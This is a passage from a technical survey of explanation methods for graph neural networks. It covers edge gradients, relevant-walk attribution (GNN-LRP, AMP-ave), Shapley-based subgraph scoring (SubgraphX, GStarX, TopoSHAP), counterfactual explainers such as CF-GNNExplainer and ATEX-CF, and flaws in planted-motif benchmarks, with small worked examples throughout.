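The simplest backward method is the edge gradient, already used on the three-node graph. One backward pass computes it for every edge. Gradient×input, integrated gradients, basic LRP and occlusion give different results in deeper networks, although He and colleagues point out that they all agree in a network with a single linear layer.

In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) applied three methods from image models to graphs: sensitivity analysis, which takes the squared size of the gradient; guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass; and LRP. They tested them on a toy problem in which a sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the contact is only virtual. In explaining why person 2 became infected, sensitivity analysis put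 most of the weight on person 2, because someone sicker at the start would be sicker at the end. Guided backpropagation identified person 1 as the source but gave the edge very little weight. LRP gave positive scores to person 1's sickness and to the contact not being virtual, and a negative score to person 2's initial health. Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP's explanation the most natural, which reflects how plausible it is more than how faithful it is to the model.

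They also noticed two difficulties that do not arise with images. The first is that if the edges have no features, no gradient or relevance reaches them, even when the presence of a connection decided the outcome. They addressed this by collecting scores at the intermediate layers, where the connections have already had their effect. The second is max pooling, in which a node takes only the largest of its incoming messages. All the relevance then flows back to one neighbour, so a person with two sick contacts appears to have caught the disease from only one of them.

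Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted class activation mapping (CAM), among other methods. It applies to networks that average the final node states and then compute a weighted sum for each class $c$. If $F_{k,n}$ is the $k$-th number in the final state of node $n$, and $w_k^c$ its weight for the class, the node's score is

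$$L^c[n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c\, F_{k,n}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM replaces the weights with average gradients, so it does not need that particular architecture and can also score earlier layers. In a companion paper on molecules, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018) reported that Grad-CAM distinguished best between classes among the four methods they tried.

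CAM scores each node by the information that ended up there, which may have come from other nodes. In the three-node graph A – B – C, with features 1, 2 and 3, all three nodes end with a state of 4, so CAM scores them equally. But A's feature contributed 2 of the total of 12, B's contributed 4 and C's contributed 6.

### Why a walk is the natural unit

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that the graph enters the calculation at every layer. In a network with $T$ layers, each term of the output is therefore a product of $T$ edge weights. For the three-node graph, the output was $p^2 + 3pq$. Any method that scores single edges has to divide $3pq$ between two edges, although neither contributes to that term without the other. Schnake and colleagues instead give the combination of edges a single score.

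They expand the output as a Taylor series in the edge weights. For networks with piecewise linear layers and no biases, they prove that only the terms of order $T$ remain, so the output is exactly a sum of scores

$$R(B) = \frac{1}{m(B)}\Big(\prod_{e \in B} p_e\Big)\Big(\prod_{e \in B} \frac{\partial}{\partial p_e}\Big) f$$

where $f$ is the output, $B$ is a collection of $T$ edges, possibly with repeats, $p_e$ is the weight of edge $e$, and $m(B)$ corrects for the repeats (it is 2 for one edge taken twice). In the example, A–B taken twice scores 1, and A–B together with B–C scores 3.

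High-order derivatives are impractical in a large network, so Schnake and colleagues split each collection of edges into walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes with one edge per layer, and it can stay at a node if the network lets nodes keep their own state. The same two edges can form the walks A→B→C and C→B→A, so walks carry more information than collections. Walks are also easier to score, because each score can be computed with a chain of first-order steps.

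In an example linear network with two layers, node a has feature 3 and reaches a target t through b and through c. Each node adds up the values it receives.

```
input          layer 1        layer 2

          /---> b=3 ---\
a=3 -----<              >---> t=6
          \---> c=3 ---/
```

The backward pass starts with the output of 6. Half of it came from b and half from c, so each receives 3. The values at b and c came entirely from a, so the walks a→b→t and a→c→t each score 3.

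In real networks a node's state contains many neurons, and the method, GNN-LRP, applies a version of the LRP rule to them. For a graph convolutional network it is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\ R_{kL\ldots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

Capital letters stand for the nodes on the walk and small letters for the neurons inside them. The activity of neuron $j$ in node $J$ is $h_j$, and the weight of the edge from $J$ to $K$ is $\lambda_{JK}$. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance that reaches $K$ from every later node. GNN-LRP keeps the part that came through $L$ separate, so it can distinguish between walks.

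The constant $\gamma$ reduces the effect of contributions that cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of +3 and −2 and has an output of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, the two inputs get scores of 3 and −2, both larger in size than the output they explain. With $\gamma = 3$, the positive weight is multiplied by four, so the contributions become 12 and −2. Dividing them by their sum of 10 gives scores of 1.2 and −0.2. This makes the scores much less noisy in deep networks, where such cancellations accumulate. However, the scores then depend on the user's choice of $\gamma$ as well as on the network.

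The methods also differ in how they handle biases. Suppose t subtracts 4 and then applies a ReLU, so that the output is 2. The baseline that Schnake and colleagues call GNN-GI multiplies gradients by edge weights along each walk. It still gives 3 and 3, which add up to three times the output. The LRP rule divides the actual output in proportion to the incoming contributions and gives 1 and 1.

Walk scores add up to coarser ones:

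- Summing the walks that start at a node gives a node score. In the linear example, a receives all 6.
- Summing the walks that cross an edge in a given layer gives 3 for each edge, and 6 for each layer.
- Summing the walks that stay inside a subgraph gives the subgraph's score. For a, b and t it is 3, which is what the network would output without c.

The last equality can fail when the network is nonlinear. With the subtraction and the ReLU, the subgraph scores 1, but removing c leaves ReLU(3 − 4) = 0.

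Schnake and colleagues tested the scores on seven trained networks for synthetic graphs, sentences, molecules and images. One test added nodes in the order that should raise the output fastest, and the other removed nodes in the order that should change it least. GNN-LRP was best, or level with GNN-GI, in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was the adding test on sentences, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23 against GNN-LRP's 20.05. Several margins were small, and the larger benefit of walks may be what they let a person see. For one sentence, a model that ignored word order counted "like" as positive although "didn't" came before it. The walks showed that a GNN running on the sentence's grammatical tree had combined the two words correctly.

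### The number of walks

If each node has ten neighbours, 1,000 walks end at a given node in a three-layer network, and each additional layer multiplies that number by ten. The original form of GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the network for each walk. Schnake and colleagues suggested abandoning a walk early if its relevance falls below a threshold, or starting with groups of nodes and refining only the important routes.

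Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compute the score of a given subgraph without listing the walks. They add up the relevance at each node before passing it down, much as $(a+b)(c+d)$ takes one multiplication instead of four. The amount of computation then grows polynomially. But the sums don't keep the relevance of each walk separate, so finding the most relevant walks requires a different algorithm.

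### Searching for the most relevant walk

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, adapt a standard method for finding the most likely sequence of hidden states in a probabilistic model. If the best route to t passes through b, the part after b must be the best route from b to t. The search can therefore work backwards and store only the best continuation at each point. This holds only if every factor along the route is non-negative, so they search by absolute value and then discard routes with negative relevance. To find the second-best route, they group the remaining routes by the layer where each first departs from the best one, and search each group.

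For routes from neuron to neuron, the resulting algorithm, EMP-neu, is exact. People usually want routes from node to node, though, and the relevance of such a walk is a sum over all the neuron routes inside it. The shortcut can then fail. Suppose node m has two neurons and passes its output on to p and to q, which send back these amounts of relevance:

| Route out of m | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
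|---|---|---|---|
| through p | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| through q | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose also that an earlier node u supplied all of neuron 1's activity, and another node w supplied all of neuron 2's. The most relevant walk is then u→m→p, with a relevance of 3. A search that stores only the best continuation from m will keep q, because q's total is higher, and return a walk with a relevance of 2.

AMP-ave, Xiong and colleagues' algorithm for node-level walks, has this risk. It chooses the next node by its total, then carries the separate neuron values forward. The choice is usually right if all the neurons in a node draw on earlier nodes in similar proportions, which the neurons in m do not. On four datasets, Xiong and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity above 0.8 between those proportions and their mean. They also compared AMP-ave with exhaustive search on ten graphs from each dataset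 and found good accuracy for $\gamma$ of 0.2 or more and low accuracy for $\gamma = 0$, but they offer no guarantee beyond these measurements.

The savings in time, here in seconds on a laptop processor, are enormous:

| Method | Small synthetic graphs | Graphs of 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, best walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, best 25 walks | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, best 1,000 walks | 2.574 | 86.006 |
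| GNNExplainer (edges only) | 0.371 | 60.621 |
| GNN-LRP, every walk | 15.879 | more than $10^{11}$ |

The last figure is over three thousand years. On the larger graphs, which simulate the spread of an infection, the five most relevant walks included the true chain of infection 94.22% of the time.

He and colleagues observed that AMP-ave applies a version of the textbook algorithm for the longest path in a graph without cycles to the computation graph. They proposed a variant that they say computes the most relevant walk exactly. It runs from the output back to the input, stores the accumulated gradient at each node, and multiplies it by the node's actual state to decide which continuation to keep. Its running time grows with the number of edges, whereas the bound that Xiong and colleagues gave for AMP-ave grows with the square of the number of nodes. He and colleagues show that the AMP-ave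 bound can be tightened in the same way. On their own infection task, with the four-layer network described earlier, their algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave, and both took about eight seconds.

That comparison puts AMP-ave at a disadvantage because it used plain gradients, which correspond to $\gamma = 0$, the setting where AMP-ave is least accurate. It also covered only nodes with a single true path. The claim of exactness also seems too strong. The published algorithm still stores one continuation per node and chooses it by its total, so in the example above it too would keep q and miss the best walk. It would be exact if each node had one neuron and no contribution were negative. Recovering the true path of an infection is also different from finding the walk with the highest score. The graphs in this test had about four incoming edges per node,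 so each prediction had a few hundred walks, and listing them all could have shown whether the algorithm found the highest-scoring one.

### Splitting each product among its factors

GOAt (Graph Output Attribution), a method from 2024, begins with a similar expansion but ends with scores for single parts. As He and colleagues describe it, GOAt writes the output of a ReLU network as a sum of products. Each product multiplies one input feature by the edges and network weights along one route, and by factors that record how much of its input each neuron on the route let through. Every distinct factor then receives an equal share of the product:

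$$I_\nu = \sum_{\mu \ni \nu} \frac{\mu}{\#\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is a product that contains the part $\nu$, and $\#\mu$ is the number of distinct factors in $\mu$. In the linear example with a, b, c and t, if we count only features and edges, each route is a product of three factors and is worth 3. Each of the four edges receives 1 and the feature of a receives 2, which adds up to 6.

He and colleagues prove that each product equals the GNN-GI score of one neuron-level walk. Before its corrections for biases and for the way neurons switch on and off, GOAt is therefore a rule for dividing up walk scores, and the algorithms that compute walk relevance can also compute it. Shapley values also divide a product equally in a linear network. GOAt obtains this division without running the network on any subgraphs, but it does not show which edges worked together, which is the information that made walks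 attractive.

### When gradients and occlusion agree

The walks also explain the earlier result that gradients and occlusion coincide in a linear network if each layer's copy of an edge has its own weight. A walk crosses exactly one edge in each layer, so no copy of an edge appears twice in any product, and the output is a straight-line function of each weight. Moving a weight from 1 to 0 therefore changes the output by exactly the slope. For an edge from $i$ to $j$ in a given layer, He and colleagues derive the common value, which in simplified notation is

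$$C(i \to j) = \frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}\cdot\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial s_i}\cdot s_i$$

where $z$ is the output, $s_i$ the state of $i$ before the layer, and $s_j$ the state of $j$ after it. Reading from the right, the factors cover everything that had reached $i$, the step from $i$ to $j$, and everything that happened afterwards. Removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their scores. Removing edges from different layers may not. In the example, a→b in the first layer and b→t in the second both score 3, but deleting both lowers the output by only 3, because they lie on the same walk.

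Gradient and occlusion scores can differ when the model is nonlinear. If t subtracts 4 before its ReLU, the gradient for b→t is still 3, but deleting the edge lowers the output from 2 to 0, so occlusion gives 2. The gradient can be more misleading when a unit is inactive. Suppose t instead computes ReLU(b − 2c), which is ReLU(3 − 6) = 0. Both edges into t have a gradient of zero, yet deleting c→t raises the output to 3, because that edge was suppressing the output entirely.

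To justify using the layerwise scores in ReLU networks, He and colleagues assume that each neuron is active with the same probability, independently of the others. The network then behaves like a linear one on average. Real neurons are unlikely to be independent, since neighbouring nodes receive overlapping inputs. Even so, layerwise gradients and occlusion gave very similar results in every layer of the infection network.

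A skip connection carries a node's state past one or more layers. In a linear network, gradients and occlusion still agree on every edge, but the scores within a layer may no longer add up to the output. For example, if t's own initial feature, say 2, goes straight to the output, the output is 8, but the scores of the second layer's edges add up to only 6. The theorem by He and colleagues on finding the best walk excludes networks with skip connections.

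### At which layer was the answer reached?

Layerwise gradients and walks both explain the final prediction. *SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead examines at which layer the network arrived at its answer, and from which part of the graph. The method keeps the first $\ell$ layers of a trained network, attaches the original final classifier, and computes the prediction. An explanation at layer $\ell$ is a connected subgraph that preserves the prediction in both the shortened and the full network, or whose removal reverses it in both. The method also separates nodes that influenced the result from those that only connect them to the target.

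Their example is a fraudulent review that the network labels correctly after one layer and wrongly after two. The explanation at the second layer points to a majority of harmless reviews two edges away, with the nearer reviews only relaying their influence. This suggests that the second round of message passing caused the mistake. One weakness is that the final classifier was trained on the last layer's states, so it may misclassify a node from an earlier layer's states even if they contain the information needed for the right answer. Yu and colleagues also favour subgraphs whose nodes influence many others and have varied states, but neither property guarantees that the network relied on those subgraphs for this prediction.

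## Which part of a graph is enough for a prediction, and which change would reverse it?

Scores for single edges mislead when the effect of one part of a graph depends on whether another part is present. For example, a network might output 1 if two particular edges are both present, and 0 otherwise. Another might output 1 if the graph contains at least one of two separate triangles, and 0 if it contains neither.

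| | Two-edge network | Two-triangle network |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one part | 0 | 1 |
| Output with neither part | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion score of each part | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

Occlusion credits each edge with the whole effect and gives both triangles zero, the score an irrelevant part would get. Shapley values avoid both errors by averaging each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added. The output changes when the second edge or the first triangle is added, so each part gets credit in half the orders. But every part then scores ½, which doesn't show whether both parts are needed or either is enough. The interaction between the parts does show this. It is the output with both parts, minus the output with each part alone, plus the output with neither, which is +1 for the edges and −1 for the triangles.

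Papillon and Miolane (*TopoSHAP*, 2026) list GraphSHAP-IQ as a method that computes such interactions exactly for GNNs. They also warn that Shapley values are unsound for choosing among interchangeable parts. Suppose any one of three triangles is enough to produce an output of 1, and an unrelated edge adds 0.4. Each triangle has a Shapley value of ⅓, so the edge ranks first with 0.4, although any triangle alone would preserve more of the output.

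### Searching for a connected subgraph

An alternative is to score whole subgraphs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduced SubgraphX, which looks for the connected subgraph with the highest score below a size limit. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go:

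1. Start with the full graph and remove one node at a time, along with its edges. If the graph falls apart, keep the largest piece.
2. Stop when the subgraph is small enough, score it, and record the score for every removal on the way down.
3. Start again from the full graph, using the record to choose better removals.
4. After 20 descents, return the best of the small subgraphs.

At each point the search picks the removal $a$ with the highest value of

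$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average final score of earlier descents that made this removal, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph right after it, and $C(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term shrinks as $C(a)$ grows, so the search tries removals it has rarely tried early on and later favours those that have led to high scores.

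A subgraph's score is its Shapley value, with the whole subgraph counted as one player and each surrounding node as another. In the two-triangle network, if the candidate subgraph is one triangle, the other players are the three nodes of the other triangle. The candidate contributes 1 unless all three nodes are added before it, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, so it scores 0.75. A candidate with only two nodes of a triangle scores 0.3.

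Yuan and colleagues make this feasible to compute with two approximations. They consider only nodes within $L$ edges of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of layers, and they average over 100 random coalitions instead of all of them. This average approaches the Shapley value only if the sampler draws every coalition size equally often. For nodes outside a coalition, they set the features to zero but keep the edges, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure.

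The limit on distance can hide redundancy. A network that classifies whole graphs combines distant parts of the graph in its readout, but if the two triangles lie more than $L$ edges apart, SubgraphX sets the features of the second to zero in every run. The first then scores 1, as it would if the second were absent.

The cost remains high. Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, and measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the explanation:

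| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, every coalition within $L$ edges | over 36,000 | not available |
| Tree search, 1,000 coalitions from the whole graph | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

Yuan and colleagues credit their approximations with an elevenfold speed-up over the second row of the table, but that row used ten times as many samples, so the limit on distance saved little in this test. The measure also favours SubgraphX, which itself scores subgraphs by averaging falls in probability, whereas GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve the prediction when kept. In pictures of molecules, SubgraphX highlighted carbon rings, which chemists associate with mutations. Yuan and colleagues counted this as a success, although Luo and colleagues had earlier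 counted the same rings against GNNExplainer.

### Coalitions that follow the graph

GraphSVX, also from 2021, gives Shapley values to single nodes and node features, according to Papillon and Miolane. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *GStarX* that such values count every coalition of nodes, even if its members aren't connected. One of their examples is a positive sentence that contains "good-natured" and "not a bad way". The Shapley value of "good" includes its effect in a coalition with "not", which makes "good" look negative, although the sentence's graph links the two words only through "bad".

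Their method, GStarX, scores nodes with the Hamiache–Navarro value, which lets a coalition profit only from its neighbours. For a connected coalition $S$ it repeatedly updates the payoff $v$:

$$v^*(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_{j \text{ next to } S} \big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(\{j\})\big]$$

The bracket is the surplus that $S$ and its neighbour $j$ produce together, and $\tau$ is the share of it that $S$ receives. A disconnected coalition gets the sum of its connected pieces' payoffs. The update is repeated until the payoffs stop changing, and each node's score is its final payoff as a single-node coalition. For example, suppose two linked nodes yield 1 together and nothing apart, and $\tau = 0.25$. Each node's payoff goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and converges to 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

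The two values differ on a chain 1 – 2 – 3 in which the output is 1 whenever both end nodes are present and node 2 makes no difference. Shapley values are ½, 0 and ½. The Hamiache–Navarro values are ¼, ½ and ¼, because the method ignores the joint effect of nodes 1 and 3 when they aren't connected. Crediting node 2 makes sense if the network passes the information through it. But a network can also combine the end nodes in its readout, and GStarX would then give half the credit to a node the network never used. Zhang and colleagues report higher fidelity than strong baselines on molecules and sentences, which suggests that assuming information passes along the edges often does little harm on such data.

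### Grouping edges and scoring rings

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes SeeExplainer, which groups edges before scoring them. In a graph of $n$ nodes, it takes the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres and assigns every other node to a centre. It splits a group in two if the edge-to-node ratios of the halves add up to more than the ratio of the whole group. It then removes each group, and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose removal lowers the output more than removing a single edge does on average.

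Chen and colleagues motivate this with a nitro group whose effect as a whole exceeds the sum of its two edges' effects. They call this synergy, but when effects are measured by deletion, it indicates redundancy, the opposite. In the two-edge network, deleting each edge separately has an effect of 1, for a sum of 2, while deleting both together also has an effect of only 1. The whole exceeds the sum in the two-triangle network, where the separate deletions have no effect. If a nitro group shows this pattern, the network can probably still detect it when half of it is missing.

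Grouping helps if the replaceable parts are in the same group, but the grouping rule uses only the shape of the graph, not the network. If the two triangles are in different groups, removing either one has no effect, the threshold is also zero, and SeeExplainer returns an empty explanation.

Papillon and Miolane's method, TopoSHAP, gives a Shapley value to each node, edge and ring in networks that compute states for all three. To remove a part, the method sets that part's features to zero, rebuilds the connections without it and leaves it out of the readout. Removing an atom leaves its ring in place. Because a ring's features usually combine those of its atoms, information about the atom can remain, which is a new form of redundancy. Papillon and Miolane used the scores to detect this redundancy and design better ring features. They also produce a compact explanation by repeatedly dropping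 the part whose removal matters least. This needs at most $(n^2+n)/2$ runs for $n$ parts but may miss the best combination. On standard tests, they report results as good as or better than those of graph explainers, at up to 112 times the speed.

### The smallest deletion that reverses a prediction

Counterfactual methods look for a smallest change to the graph that reverses the prediction. Even a perfect counterfactual method and a perfect search for a sufficient subgraph return different answers on the two small cases:

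| | Smallest sufficient part | Smallest deletion that reverses the output |
|---|---|---|
| Two-edge network | both edges | either edge |
| Two-triangle network | either triangle | one edge from each triangle |

All four answers are correct. In a network where extra edges never lower the output, a deletion reverses the prediction only if it breaks every sufficient subgraph. Redundancy therefore makes a sufficient part easy to find and a counterfactual hard to find. A chemist who wants to make a molecule with two toxic groups harmless needs the answers in the second column.

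Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for the fewest edge deletions that change the class of a node. They use a mask on the adjacency matrix, as GNNExplainer does, but round each weight to 0 or 1 before running the network, so that every candidate is a real graph. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{1}[\text{class unchanged}]\cdot\big(-\log P(\text{original class})\big) + \beta \cdot (\text{edges deleted})$$

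While the predicted class stays the same, the first term lowers the probability of the original class. Once the class changes, that term becomes zero, and the remaining penalty on deletions leads the method to restore edges. The method runs for up to 500 rounds and keeps the smallest deletion that changed the class. Unlike GNNExplainer, it doesn't require the user to choose the explanation's size in advance.

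Lucic and colleagues tested it on synthetic graphs with planted motifs. They counted an explanation as correct if it deleted only edges inside the motif.

| Graphs | Edges deleted | Correct | Nodes with no counterfactual found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 2.09 | 94% | 21% |
| Tree-Grid | 1.47 | 96% | 7% |
| BA-Shapes | 2.39 | 96% | 39% |

For comparison, Lucic and colleagues deleted the edges in GNNExplainer's explanations, each of which had as many edges as the motif. The prediction stayed the same for 55%, 35% and 82% of the nodes. They point out that GNNExplainer was not built for this task. The result confirms that the edges that are enough for a prediction are often not the ones whose removal would reverse it.

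Another baseline deleted every edge of the explained node. In Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, this never changed the prediction for a node in a motif, although deleting one or two well-chosen edges usually did. Deleting every edge may have had no effect because the training data contained nothing like an isolated node.

In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) got different results with CF-GNNExplainer. It found counterfactuals for every node in BA-Shapes but for only 39% of those in Tree-Cycles, where Lucic and colleagues had reached 79%. Only 64% of the deleted edges in BA-Shapes and 59% in Tree-Cycles touched the planted motif. The measures differ and the trained networks may too, so these results do not refute the original figures, but they suggest that those figures depend heavily on the setup.

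### Using the network's decision boundaries

CF-GNNExplainer treats each prediction separately, so it may find a deletion that changes the prediction only because of a quirk of that graph. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, try to avoid this with RCExplainer, which starts from what many predictions have in common. After its last message-passing layer, a network that classifies whole graphs represents each graph by a list of numbers, its embedding. If the remaining layers use only ReLUs or similar functions, flat boundaries divide the space of embeddings into regions with one predicted class each. For example, if a network computes class scores of $2a$ and $a+b$ from an embedding $(a,b)$, the boundary is the line $a=b$.

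A large network has too many boundaries to list. RCExplainer samples them by taking the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores at the embeddings of randomly chosen graphs. It then combines boundaries one by one until they enclose a region with many graphs of one class and few of any other. Finally, it trains a small network to select edges so that the selected subgraph stays inside the region and the rest of the graph falls outside it.

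The selected edges should therefore be both sufficient and necessary. In the two-edge network, the pair of edges meets both conditions. In the two-triangle network, one triangle is sufficient but not necessary, because the rest of the graph still contains the other. Adding one edge of the second triangle to the selection meets both conditions, because no complete triangle remains outside it. Bajaj and colleagues report that their method is faster than earlier explainers and has better fidelity, robustness and accuracy.

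Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, impose the same two conditions and require them to hold even after a limited number of edges appear or disappear elsewhere in the graph. They prove that checking such an explanation can be co-NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

### When the missing edge is the reason

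Deleting parts of a graph cannot reverse a prediction that depends on something being absent. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant. The rule approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so she is rejected. Deleting edges cannot give her more connections, so the only counterfactual is an added edge.

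Additions make the search much larger, since most pairs of nodes in a graph have no edge. ATEX-CF takes its candidates from adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. An existing attack method proposes new edges to nodes whose position in the graph gives them a strong influence on the target, and ATEX-CF adds the existing edges nearby as candidates for deletion. Each candidate gets a number between −1 and 1, which the method rounds to "delete", "leave" or "add". It adjusts these numbers to minimise

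$$\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2\,(\text{number of edits}) + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{plau}}$$

The first term works as in CF-GNNExplainer. The last term penalises sudden changes in the number of a node's neighbours and in how densely those neighbours are linked. Afterwards, the method drops any edit that isn't needed to reverse the prediction.

In a comparison of ten methods on six datasets, ATEX-CF had an average rank of 2.4, against 4.7 for the runner-up, CF-GNNExplainer, and came first in 20 of 30 comparisons. Three of the five measures correspond to terms in its own loss, so part of this lead is expected. An experiment on Cora, a citation network, is a better test of the added edges. Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty for adding an edge. When additions and deletions had the same penalty, ATEX-CF reversed 70% of predictions, using an average of 0.77 additions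 and 1.01 deletions. When the penalty for an addition exceeded the whole budget, which ruled additions out, it reversed 42%.

Candidates that come from attacks can also mislead, because attacks are designed to find weaknesses, and an edge that fools the network may have little to do with how it normally makes predictions. Lucic and colleagues distinguish attacks from counterfactual explanations by their purpose, but the same search returns the same edge whatever its purpose.

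### Impossible molecules and unlikely friends

A counterfactual change can reverse the network's prediction but produce a graph that could not exist in reality. In a molecule, an added edge can give a carbon atom more than the four bonds it can form, and a deleted edge can split the molecule in two. Such a result may still show how the network responds, but it is useless as a drug design. It is also weak evidence about how the network behaves on real molecules, because the network never trained on anything like it.

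One response is to restrict which edits a method can make. Villia and colleagues describe two methods that do this. MEG builds rules from chemistry into its search, so it is hard to use outside chemistry. C2Explainer adds edges only from a list fixed in advance. Other methods learn what realistic graphs look like. CLEAR does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses graphs and reconstructs them, but it needs a causal model of the data, which users often lack. D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, which learns to recover graphs from noisy versions.

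The penalties in ATEX-CF can miss what makes an edit unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues want to avoid advising Alice to befriend a billionaire, but their penalty on neighbours divides the change by one plus the node's original number of neighbours. A new edge therefore adds a penalty of 0.25 at a peer with three connections and only 0.01 at a billionaire with 99. The term for linked neighbours may offset this difference, but neither term depends on wealth. When some edits are harder than others, the adjustable penalty on additions gives users more direct control, though it applies equally to all additions.

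Small edits are not necessarily realistic either. On four sets of synthetic graphs, Villia and colleagues tried combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until one reversed the prediction. This crude search reversed every prediction with an average of 1 to 1.3 edits, while a recent method, GIST, made about 30 edits and reversed 57% to 79%. But only 24% to 65% of the search's edits touched the motif that determined the label. On real molecules with about 25 bonds, D4Explainer reversed 90% of predictions, but it averaged 10.5 edits and took more than five hours to train. CF², which only deletes edges, averaged about two edits but succeeded for only 22% of the molecules. Lucic and colleagues advise treating counterfactuals as candidate changes, because what someone can change depends on the situation.

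## How can anyone tell whether a graph explanation is right?

Many of the tests so far scored an explainer against a pattern that researchers had planted in artificial graphs. They planted one because nobody can look up the true explanation of a trained network's prediction. *Zorro* (2021) compares trying to do so to asking the model what it was thinking. Researchers who generate the graphs know what determines the labels, but the network may have relied on something else. Much of the argument about testing explainers concerns this possibility.

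### Planted motifs

Ying and colleagues built BA-Shapes from a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours. They attached 80 five-node "houses" to it and then added some random edges. The GNN classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and the GNN classifies each node as part of a ring or part of the tree. In BA-2Motifs, which Luo and colleagues introduced, each graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, and the GNN classifies the whole graph.

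The expected explanation is the set of edges in the motif, and the usual score is again the AUC, which measures how often a motif edge ranks above an edge outside the motif.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) identifies faults in how researchers generate the graphs, score the explanations and present them. One fault is scoring with the AUC, which can be high for a poor explanation when motif edges are rare. Suppose a node's computation graph has 6 motif edges and 100 others, and an explainer ranks 10 of the others above the whole motif. The AUC is 0.9, even though the six top-ranked edges are all wrong. Average precision, which summarises the precision–recall curve, is 0.25. Another fault is cutting the explanation to the motif's known size, as Ying and colleagues did, because this gives the explainer part of the answer.

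Himmelhuber and colleagues also point out that part of a motif can be enough to determine the label. In BA-2Motifs, the house is itself a five-node ring with one extra edge across it, so a network could separate the two classes by that edge alone, or by the two nodes to which it gives a third neighbour. The mismatch between the motif and what the network uses is worse in Tree-Cycles. Every node starts with the same features, so a message-passing network can't distinguish a ring from a chain of nodes with two neighbours each, because both produce the same messages. It can still label most nodes correctly by counting neighbours, since nodes inside a binary tree have three. An explainer that returned the complete ring would get a perfect score even though the network can't detect the ring.

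### When the network did not use the planted pattern

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this kind of mismatch as a general objection to scoring explanations against ground truth. A low score may mean that the explainer failed, or that the explanation is correct and the network never used the motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews the pitfalls they identified.

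One of them comes from bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its scores. Suppose a network for BA-2Motifs computes 2 if the graph contains a house and 0 otherwise, subtracts 1, and predicts "house" if the result is positive. A graph with a ring gets −1, and would still get −1 without the ring, because the network predicts "ring" whenever there is no house. The right explanation for that prediction contains no edges, but the test would score it as a complete failure.

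Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. If a graph contains two copies of the motif, or a motif that can be identified from any one of several parts, the network may respond to only one copy or part, and there is no reason to expect an explainer to return the rest.

An explainer can also score well without explaining anything. In the node-classification tests, the motif surrounds the target node, so returning the nearest edges does well. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a comparison of explainers, found that personalised PageRank did best on the synthetic benchmarks. This method ranks nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps returning to the target node. It never runs the network, so those benchmarks can't be measuring mainly faithfulness.

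The remaining pitfalls concern the network itself. A poorly trained GNN may make predictions without a sound basis, and some architectures force information from outside the motif into the calculation. Neither problem should lower an explainer's score.

### Tasks that leave the network less choice

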